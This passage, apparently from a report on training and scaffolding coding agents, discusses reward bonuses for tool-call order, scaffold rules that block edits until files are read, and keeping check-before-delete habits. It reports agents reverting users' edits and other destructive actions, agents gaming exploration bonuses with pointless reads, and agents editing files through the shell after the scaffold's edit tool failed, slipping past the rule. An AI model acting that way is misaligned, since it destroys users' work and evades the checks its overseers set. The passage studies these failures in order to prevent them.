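Even a small bonus could have a large effect on a free order. The equation for tool use also works with average rewards in place of accuracies, so if two orders succeed equally often and one earns an extra 0.05 points, that order should eventually replace the other. The agent can also earn the bonus without checking anything useful. Two reads of an irrelevant file would satisfy Oderinwale's exploration rule, and a bonus for calling `stat_file` would reward the call whatever the agent did with the result.

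Rewarding the outcome that a check should protect avoids some of these problems. OpenAI trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex this way, according to the model's system card. The company had found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. So during reinforcement learning, a simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. The agent could do this by inspecting the changes first, but the reward didn't depend on the order of its tool calls.

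Destructive actions have remained a concern in later models. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-5.6 that the model behaved destructively at a rate of 0.019% in internal simulations, up from 0.003% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributed this partly to the model assuming it could do anything the user had not clearly prohibited. Both models are different from GPT-5.3-Codex, so the increase doesn't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex's training worked.

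### Rules in the scaffold

A scaffold can enforce an order without retraining the model, for example by rejecting an edit until the agent has read the file. The effect depends on what the agent already does. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined 500 runs by Qwen3-coder and found that its first edit to the source code typically came 60% of the way through a run, after a lot of reading and testing. A rule that required some reading before the first edit would rarely affect such an agent.

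In a different intervention, Patel and colleagues' scaffold blocks the agent's first edit and sends the task and the record so far to a second model, which writes a repair plan. The agent then continues with the plan in its conversation. With GPT-5.6 Sol writing the plans, Qwen3-coder's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by 16.8 percentage points in the OpenHands scaffold. Much of this gain may come from a stronger model's advice, but the result shows that a scaffold can make an agent reconsider at a chosen moment without changing its parameters.

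The scaffold has to recognize an edit for such a rule to work. Thupakula (2026), in *Before the First Edit?*, tested three rules on 39 prepared actions, of which 24 changed source code. Some used an editing tool, while others changed files through shell commands or short programs:

| Calls that trigger the rule | Source changes caught in advance (of 24) | Other actions interrupted (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
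| Editing tool only | 3 | 6 |
| Editing tool and listed shell commands | 9 | 9 |
| Every tool call | 24 | 15 |

Thupakula chose many of these actions because they were hard to detect, so the counts don't measure how often agents evade such rules in practice. Public runs from the *PAUSE* experiments give a better idea. In a scaffold called Pi, the rule never triggered in 239 of 500 runs, and 136 of those runs still changed an existing Python file. In 90 of them, a call to the editing tool failed, and the agent then tried to change the same file through the shell. The records rarely show exactly when a file changed, but in seven runs the agent happened to read the same code just before and after a shell command, and the code had changed.

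Most of the failed calls had a formatting error, and the shell was the obvious alternative, so the agents were probably not trying to avoid the rule. In SWE-agent, the rule also missed source edits in all 19 tasks involving the testing program pytest, apparently because its list of source folders omitted the one where pytest keeps its code.

In Thupakula's experiments with small local models, the plan came before the first source change in all 51 runs where the agent changed the source. But the agent always made that change with the editing tool, so the experiments did not test what happens when an agent edits through the shell.

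A rule requiring a read before an edit would have the same gaps. A scaffold can close them by comparing the files before and after each action and undoing any change to a file the agent had not yet read. Even then, the rule ensures only that the agent opened the file, not that the contents influenced the edit. The rule also leaves the model's preference in place, so a developer must switch it off to test whether the model has learned to read first.

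### Habits worth keeping

Some habits aren't worth correcting. An agent that always checks the weather before the trains loses nothing by it, and a poorly chosen correction can do a lot of damage, as Tang and Yen's supervised tuning shows. A predictable order may even make the agent's work easier for a person to review.

An agent's habit of checking a file before deleting it is worth preserving, even if the check rarely changes the outcome. Suppose a lookup takes two seconds and deleting the wrong file destroys eight hours of someone's work. The lookup is worthwhile if it prevents such a loss more than once in 14,400 deletions. Losses that rare would have little effect on reinforcement learning. At that rate, a training run of 81,920 attempts, the size of each main run in *PRIOR*, would include only about six tasks in which the lookup mattered. Even a small penalty for extra calls would outweigh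 them. To preserve the habit, a developer would have to include such tasks far more often in training than users encounter them, and then test whether the agent had started making needless checks elsewhere.
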